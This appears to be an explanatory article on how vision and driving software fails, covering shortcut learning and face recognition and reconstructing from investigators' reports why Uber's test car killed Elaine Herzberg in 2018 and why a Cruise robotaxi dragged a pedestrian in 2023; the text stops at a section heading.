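# Documented failures of computer-vision systems: misread pedestrians, background shortcuts in image classifiers, and face-recognition errors in public

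## How does a machine get from a camera image to a decision?

Computer vision is the field concerned with extracting information from images, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or whose face a camera has recorded. Research goes back to the 1960s, but since the early 2010s most working systems have relied on neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends more on millions of internal numbers, adjusted using example images, than on rules written by a programmer. Such systems now steer cars, sort photo libraries, unlock phones and search police databases.

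The same bad outcome can have different causes. When a car hits a pedestrian, its software may have failed to detect her, detected her but given her the wrong label, or labelled her correctly but misjudged where she was heading. A bystander could not tell which of these happened, but each needs a different repair.

### A pedestrian, stage by stage

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. If a woman steps off the kerb forty metres ahead of the car, the system first has to sense her. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the sensors on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had ten cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing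 reflected laser light. A camera frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers for the red, green and blue brightness at each point, with no labels to show which points belong to a pedestrian.

Detection is the step that finds objects and where they are. The software typically draws a box around part of the image or gives a position in metres. If it misses a pedestrian, every later stage proceeds as if that person were not there. It can also mistake a shadow or a plume of steam for an obstacle.

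Classification then assigns a label. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for unknown objects. A wrong label does harm when later stages treat the assigned class differently from the correct one. A car that brakes for a pedestrian it has labeled a "bicycle" can still avoid hitting them.

A single camera frame shows the woman's position but not her motion. To estimate her motion, tracking software links detections of her over time and treats them as one object. If she is 3.0 metres to the left of the car's path and half a second later 2.3 metres, she is approaching it at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. The link can break when a parked van hides her or the detector misses her for a few frames, and the software then treats her as a new object with no recorded motion. When two people walk close together, the tracker may also confuse them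 and assign one person's movement to the other.

Path prediction estimates where the woman will go next from her tracked motion and from what the software assumes about objects with her label. Uber's software generally assigned an object labelled "vehicle" in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane, then generated several possible trajectories from that goal and the tracking history. At 45 miles per hour, the car covers about 20 metres per second and reaches the woman's position in two seconds. In that time she walks 2.8 metres, most of the width of a lane, so a forecast that she will stand still wrongly places her beside the car's path when the car arrives.

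In the last step, a planning module picks a trajectory for the car, and a control module turns it into steering, throttle and braking. Even with a perfect forecast, the car may brake too late. It may also brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there and be hit from behind. Making a system quicker to brake usually causes more false alarms, so engineers have to balance the two errors.

This division of labour was the standard design for more than two decades, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) names two widely used software platforms, Autoware and Apollo, that handle detection, tracking and prediction in separate submodules. The design is weakest where one module hands its results to the next. Modules often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on a more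 integrated design, finds that nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors from accumulating between stages within the time a moving car allows. A planner that receives "vehicle, stationary" cannot check the original image. The same paper notes that engineers can more easily trace an error in a modular system to the stage that made it, which is important for studying failures.

Newer systems separate these stages less clearly. An end-to-end system learns the whole task at once, from sensor readings to driving commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved to one in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes a mixed approach in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It trains its networks together,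 but they still produce an explicit list of objects, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. In the Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" is a training strategy, which a system with separate modules can also use. All of these cars still have to detect people and predict where they are going, but a single network may leave investigators no recorded label or predicted path to examine.

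### Classifiers and face recognition

An image classifier takes a picture, computes a score for each label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. It does not track objects or forecast their movement, and a basic classifier does not report where in the picture an object is. A correct answer such as "dog" therefore doesn't show which part of the picture produced it.

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides face recognition into three parts. A detector finds the face and crops it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A network turns the crop into a face template, a list of numbers computed so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. A comparator then computes a similarity score from two templates. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*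 (2026) distinguishes one-to-one matching, as when a phone checks its owner's face, from one-to-many matching, which searches a database. A search usually returns a ranked list of the most similar faces. It can miss the right person or produce a false match, in which the system reports that images of two different people match. How often each error happens depends partly on the similarity threshold, the score above which the system reports a match.

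### Learning from examples

These networks learn from labeled examples rather than from a written definition of a pedestrian or a face. Developers collect images, attach the correct label to each, and run them through the network. A formula called the loss produces a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The training program then slightly adjusts each of the network's internal numbers to lower the loss, and repeats this over many images. For face recognition, the label is the person's identity, and a training set can include tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, according to the National Academies. For end-to-end driving, the label can be what a human driver did with the wheel and pedals in the same situation.

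A network might do well on its training images by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back a random share of the images as a test set and measure accuracy on those. This detects memorising but few other faults, because the training and test images still share the same cameras, places, weather and photographers' habits.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: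 the network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule a network has learned. The rule also depends on the network's design. The paper notes that a convolutional network, a common type that applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule.

Moving the shapes is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a less artificial case. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Shifts are nearly the norm in face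 recognition because, according to the National Academies, developers rarely train on images from the place where a customer will use the system. A shift can also cause failures without a misleading cue. For example, a blurred photograph taken at night contains less information about a face, whatever the network has learned.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change, because it does not use the intended feature. It relies instead on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the data but is not part of the label's meaning, such as the link between the top right corner and the label "star".

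Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "world model", as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). Here it means a system's internal representation of what exists, where it is and how it will change, which the system maintains even when part of the scene is out of view, such as when a pedestrian walks behind a van. This includes object permanence, which means treating an object as still present after it can no longer be seen. Waymo (2026) also gave the name "World Model" to a system that generates artificial camera and lidar scenes for simulated driving.

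### What kind of system, and what kind of evidence

Retellings of famous machine-vision failures often leave out context, especially whether anybody was using the system. Waymo's robotaxis are a product in public service. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a product, but it counts as driver assistance, which means it steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. The Uber car of 2018 was a test vehicle on public roads, running software still in development, with an employee on board to take over. The star-and-moon network was never used outside the paper that describes it. A failure in a network like that proves that training can produce a certain error, but finding out whether a product on sale makes the same error requires testing the product.

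The fullest accounts of crashes come from accident investigators, but these accounts are few and slow to appear. The NTSB adopted its final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), twenty months after the event. Investigators also depend on the company for much of what they know. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the data summary and the sensor playback, and it ran the simulation of how its revised software would have handled the same scene. The three-person group that studied the car's automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for self-driving and a Volvo adviser. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists as a gap that no rule requires companies to record how their automated systems operate.

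As a safeguard, companies that take part in an NTSB investigation certify that they joined to assist the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. A federal statute, quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, also keeps the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages, which gives a company less reason to slant its account. The technical sequence of events in such a report deserves considerable trust, more than a company's estimate of how well its repair works.

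Crash counts are weaker evidence of a system's safety than they appear. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or driver-assistance system was in use during the previous 30 seconds. Companies must report even if they have not verified the information, and they may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. A maker of driver-assistance systems may never learn of a crash in a privately owned car. NHTSA does not adjust the counts for miles driven, so a company may have many reports because its system is dangerous, its fleet is large, or its cars have good data links.

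In a recall filing, a manufacturer tells the regulator what the defect is, how many vehicles may have it and what the remedy will be. The filing is good evidence that the problem exists, since companies are reluctant to recall vehicles, but the manufacturer chooses the wording and often describes the fault in a sentence or two. A court complaint can be far more detailed, but it argues one side's case, and many suits settle before anyone tests the allegations. Complaints are most useful where they quote police records or internal documents that others can check. Press reports are much more informative when the reporter has the video or the arrest file than when the reporter repeats a company's statement. They may be the only source for incidents outside the United States.

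Controlled experiments can show the effect of a single factor, which crash reports seldom can. If a researcher changes only the background of a photograph and the network's label changes, the background made the difference. But the researcher also chose the network and the pictures, and an error rate on pictures picked for their difficulty is a poor guide to how often the same error happens on a street.

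## Why did Uber's test car not recognise the woman it killed in 2018?

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck her at 39 miles per hour. She died at the scene and was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

According to the NTSB's final report, the road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet to the north. A brick pattern on the median beside her looked like a footpath, but signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Its automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat.

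The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. This was early enough to avoid the crash, but the steps after detection failed. The car's forward video makes the crash look almost unavoidable because it shows her only in the last two seconds. However, the car did not depend on cameras alone, and NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that they could see much better than the video suggests.

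### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's timeline gives the label that the software attached to Herzberg at each moment and the path it forecast for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast path and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No forecast; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
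| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
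| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The word "pedestrian" does not appear in the label column. The car's speed fell because it had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. It did not adjust its speed in response to Herzberg until the last fifth of a second before impact.

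Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, at a fairly steady 5 to 6 feet per second. Projecting her motion forward in a straight line from almost any point during that time would have placed her in the car's lane when the car arrived.

### Goals and tracking history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from where the sensors had already detected it (its tracking history) and from an assumption about where objects with that label usually head (its goal). The software generally assumed that a "bicycle" in a traffic lane, like a "vehicle", would move along the lane with the traffic.

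The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a rule that contributed greatly to the failure. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's tracking history to forecast its path. The sensors kept detecting Herzberg, but each time her label changed, the software forecast her path as if she were a new object with no recorded motion.

At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle". The software stopped using her earlier positions and forecast that this vehicle would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds, the label had held long enough for the software to build a short new history. It combined that history with the goal for vehicles and forecast that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. The label then changed several more times in the next second or so, and the process restarted each time. Neither of the NTSB's reports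 explains why Uber's engineers chose to discard earlier positions when the label changed.

Relabelling explains only part of the failure. About four seconds passed between the first lidar detection and when the software registered an emergency, and the label did not change for roughly half of that time.

From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the software labelled the woman "other". It assigned no goal to objects with this label, since it could not assume a direction of travel for something it had not identified. It treated them as static, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Her movement across the road during that second therefore did not change the forecast.

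From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle. This time it had a tracking history, and she walked another five or six feet towards the car's lane, yet it still predicted that she would ride along the lane to the left. The assumed goal of following the lane seems to have outweighed her observed motion. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many more factors than its table lists, so the exact weighting is unknown.

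The forecast made 1.5 seconds before impact was the most dangerous. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane and again classified as a static "other", and the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds the label went back to "bicycle". Because she was now in the car's lane, the goal the software usually assigned to bicycles put her directly in front of the car. The software detected the emergency from her position and never forecast that she was crossing the road.

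*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), a paper on debugging driving software, uses the crash to show how hard it is to attribute an error to one component. A wrong forecast can come from the prediction module or from a wrong label it received. The paper proposes asking what would have happened if either the prediction or the labelling had worked perfectly. Uber's design allows a partial answer. The software could have forecast a crossing from Herzberg's measured speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label. It is less clear what would have happened if it had mislabelled her but kept her tracking history, because the second she spent as a "bicycle" suggests that it might still have predicted she would follow the lane. Neither of the NTSB's reports describes a simulation that changed only the label or only the handling of her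 history.

The Uber car's software failed to connect what it sensed into one person moving in one direction. This failure matters in the dispute over whether such cars need a better world model. Object permanence was not the problem, because Herzberg was never hidden from the car's sensors. Later systems have lost track of pedestrians in other ways. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that a Cruise robotaxi dropped its track of a woman two seconds before hitting her in 2023.

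### Could the car recognise a jaywalker?

In November 2019 the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents on the crash, and a short explanation spread quickly. Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The IEEE Spectrum article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further and said that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian "unless they were near a crosswalk". *Blind Spot*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, said the model used the crosswalk as a feature for classifying pedestrians, which would make the crash a textbook case of shortcut learning. The explanation still circulates. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a summary that gives the alleged flaw as "not recognising the jaywalking pedestrian".

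The journalists had a basis for this. The NTSB wrote in its *Vehicle Automation Report* that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her goal, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. It added that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. This wording gives the missing crosswalk as the reason for both failures. The final report has a very similar sentence, and anyone who read only that sentence would reasonably conclude that the classifier needed a crosswalk to recognise a pedestrian.

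Other passages in the same documents contradict that reading. In the analysis chapter of its final report, the NTSB states that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. According to both reports, the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but it might still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, provided it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. That condition would be pointless if the software could not apply the label away from a crosswalk.

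Uber's repair also suggests that the system assumed pedestrians would use crosswalks when it predicted their paths, rather than when it classified them. After the crash, Uber added crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal for a pedestrian, which the NTSB lists as a change to path prediction. The NTSB does not mention any change to stop the classifier relying on crosswalks.

The popular account is right about path prediction but unsupported about classification. Engineers had designed the system to assign a goal to pedestrians near a crosswalk but not to pedestrians elsewhere. For the classification failure, the documents give no cause beyond the ambiguous sentence and a remark that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The missing jaywalking goal may not have affected this crash directly, because the system assigned such goals only to objects it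 had labelled "pedestrian", and it never gave Herzberg that label.

The classifier could still have learned to rely on crosswalks. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of who was responsible for the crash, notes that Uber used machine-learned components to detect and classify objects and to predict their paths. The car also carried a detailed map that included road markings. But showing this reliance would take evidence such as the training images, or a test in which the same woman with the same bicycle appears at a crosswalk and away from one, and the NTSB's reports contain neither.

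Other, more ordinary explanations are also untested. Lidar first detected Herzberg at about 100 metres, close to the sensor's stated range of "over 100 meters", where a person reflects few laser pulses. She was side-on to the car with a bicycle beside her, so the two could have formed one unfamiliar shape, for which the label "bicycle" was partly correct. She does not appear in the forward camera's recording until about two seconds before impact, after the system had already changed its label for her many times.

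Regardless of what the classifier had learned, Uber knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, and the operators' training on a closed course included motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car.

### Why the car did not brake

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then withheld braking under a feature Uber called "action suppression". The delay was designed to last one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

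The NTSB found that the system alerted the operator only after the one-second suppression of braking had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's article instead places the alert at the start of the suppression.

Action suppression applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first limit is about 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. If the hazard remained after one second, the software worked out whether braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

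The limits on the car's braking mattered as much as the one-second delay. At the rate its braking was allowed to increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and Herzberg was 1.2 seconds away. By that calculation, if the car had started braking at once within these limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, a severe impact.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be reasonable in a system still in development, where false alarms are common. It objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake once a crash had become unavoidable, because together they left almost everything to the operator.

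In May 2018, Fortune (2018) reported a claim by Uber executives that the software dismissed objects in its path too readily. The NTSB's timeline only loosely supports this, because the software never rejected Herzberg as a false reading and kept producing labels and forecasts for her until the crash. But the braking rules clearly show the same concern with avoiding false alarms to keep the drive smooth.

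### The Volvo brakes that Uber had switched off

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. The NTSB's reports do not support the claim in *Blind Spot* that the reason was that the emergency systems were known to behave erratically.

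Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its City Safety system active, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the car still avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

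These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed in its model that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also says that City Safety works for pedestrians at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time, and can reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph when it brakes for one. With that limit, a car braking from more than 43 mph seems unlikely to slow to below 10 mph.

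Tests by organisations other than Volvo give some support to the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the same speed, using a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. A system on sale to the public would very likely have made the crash less severe, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed it without replacing all its functions.

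### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Both its final report and its investigation page attribute that failure to her personal phone, which distracted her throughout the trip.

There is strong evidence that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was distracted. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards where she had put it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her last downward glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

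The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react. The car was coming out of a bend when its radar first detected her, and drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their lane, so even an attentive operator might not have noticed her until 3.9 seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but that officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for someone.

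Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, disputes the police measurement and the assumed reaction time, and argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The objection is somewhat persuasive at the lower end of the range, since two seconds at night is not long to notice, understand and respond to someone in an unexpected place. But the NTSB claimed only that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and Vasquez had about one second.

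The NTSB also faulted Uber for relying on one person's attention. People watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log the system's behaviour. It then switched to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars.

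Uber also rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB found that Uber's failures in assessing risk, overseeing operators and guarding against their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

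It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to IEEE Spectrum, the state's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

The NTSB chose this cause because it reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes and that its developer must plan for them. One of its formal findings is that Uber failed to manage the risk that the software would misclassify someone crossing mid-block and mispredict their path.

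Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to Ryan et al. But the car's operator, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

### What Uber changed, and its rerun of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

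Uber's software changes correspond closely to the failures in the timeline. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path. Uber removed action suppression in stages, and the car would brake hard even when it could only soften an impact. Braking could build up four times as fast. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 metres per second squared, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before reaching Herzberg, with this faster build-up, would have hit her at roughly 23 mph, by the same arithmetic as before. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

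Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. This is weak evidence that the same would be true at the speeds the old software drove, because the new tests were on one short loop at little more than half the speed. A false alarm is also more dangerous at 45 mph than at 25 mph.

At the investigators' request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate how the revised system would have handled the crash. According to Uber, this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started to brake more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

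The result is plausible, because at that distance the car had ample room to stop even with gentle braking. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had been able to study for six months, and neither NTSB report describes an independent repeat. Success on one known crash is also weak evidence of how the software would handle a different person in a different place. The September version also contained changes that the NTSB did not describe, so the rerun cannot show which change produced the correct label, or why the software in the car that night never produced it.

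## Have later robotaxis lost track of people they had already seen?

Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Five years later, a robotaxi in San Francisco labelled another woman correctly and tracked her for 36 seconds, then lost track of her about two seconds before it ran her over.

The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that sold driverless rides. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, it was waiting, empty, at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, stopped in the Nissan's lane, and seems to have waved at the oncoming traffic to let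 her through. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

Most of the technical detail comes from a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted version as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from both documents and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

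### From a correct track to none

The table combines Exponent's figures with speeds that Koopman read from its graphs. Time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time (seconds) | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for the red light | Lidar detects the woman; the software labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the far crosswalk |
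| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | About 15 | The forecast paths of the woman and the Nissan now point to a possible collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software drops her track and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
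| −0.3 | About 19 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Impact, which the software registers as a side collision |
| +1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car moves off again and drags her |
| +8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

By 4.8 seconds before impact, the software had enough information to predict the first collision, because it was tracking both the woman and the Nissan and its forecasts put them on paths that could meet. But the planning module compared each forecast only with the Cruise car's intended path. Neither forecast crossed that path, so the car kept accelerating. Exponent states that the system did not consider whether the Nissan might hit the woman. The Cruise car briefly moved slightly to the right within its lane, which Koopman thinks may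 have been a response to the woman standing in the next lane.

Both forecasts could therefore be right while the software failed to detect that they conflicted. Checking them against each other would raise many false alarms, because forecast paths often cross on a busy street and somebody almost always slows down. After the crash, a Cruise employee made a version of this argument in an internal discussion that Koopman quotes, writing that nobody could reasonably expect the other car to speed up and hit her. A robotaxi that braked at every such conflict would stop constantly, but it could still respond by not accelerating further, which is much less disruptive.

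The Nissan then carried the woman for about 1.7 seconds, first on its bonnet and then on its roof, while it swerved left and back to the right. The Cruise software lost track of her roughly halfway through, probably because tracking software links a new detection to an old one by checking that the object has moved about as far as expected. The software had estimated her speed at 2.6 mph, but she was suddenly travelling at roughly the speed of a car, in a posture that few training images of pedestrians would include. Cruise redacted most of the passages about its tracking software, so this explanation is a guess.

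The Nissan hit the pedestrian in view of the robotaxi's cameras. Over the next few seconds, the software detected her intermittently but did not track her steadily. About half a second after the software stopped tracking her, the robotaxi began to accelerate gently again.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped short of the woman if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a system that relied on detecting her there would have had to request braking immediately. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, so using that collision as the trigger would have given the system 2.1 more seconds to respond.

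Exponent nevertheless concluded that contact "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline, unless it assumed a very slow reaction. The braking analysis may explain the discrepancy, but Cruise redacted much of it. On the published numbers, Koopman is right that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time.

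The comparison with a human driver is more favorable to Cruise. Exponent assumed that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. That conclusion holds for most of the range, but a driver who responded to the first collision in 2.0 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before impact, just within the deadline Exponent calculated for the car.

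The car began braking a quarter of a second before impact and had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her. It braked because its sensors detected something in the space ahead, but its software was not accurately tracking it.

Koopman also looks at what the car did earlier, while the woman was still crossing its lane. The car sped up by 8 mph in those 2.6 seconds because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. But California's vehicle code requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed, and Koopman argues that the car may have broken this rule. A slower car would also have been further back when the Nissan threw her into its lane.

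He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts that the car accelerated towards a pedestrian because of a confident forecast, which a careful human would not do. But when the car then reacts late, Exponent compares it with a human who could not have reacted faster. The objection is fair, particularly since robotaxi companies often advertise that their cars have better sensors and faster reactions than people.

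### Why it drove on with her underneath

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe the impact was and where it hit the car, then chose how to stop. For a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The software treated a side collision as less severe, and the car then moved toward the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

The software located the impact using tracks from the moments just before it. By then the woman was so close to the car that its lidars could detect little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software registered a side collision.

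The car was already in the outermost lane, which the software should have accepted as a place to stop. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. Exponent calls the software's error about the location of the impact the root cause of the second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had had correct information on either point.

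The software's label for the woman made no difference at this stage, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. An "unknown object" therefore received the same cautious response as a pedestrian. A similar rule for predicting movement might have helped Herzberg. The rule did not help in San Francisco because the software had the woman's position wrong.

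The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it pulled away. During the next seven seconds, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement, and the growing mismatch between the wheels eventually triggered a fault state that stopped the car for an apparent mechanical problem. According to a passage in Quinn Emanuel's report that Koopman cites, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

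The system mostly worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the narrow sense.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something presumed to be a person should wait for a human to look before it moves. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly, though the reports contain no direct evidence of this.

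### Cruise's account and Koopman's

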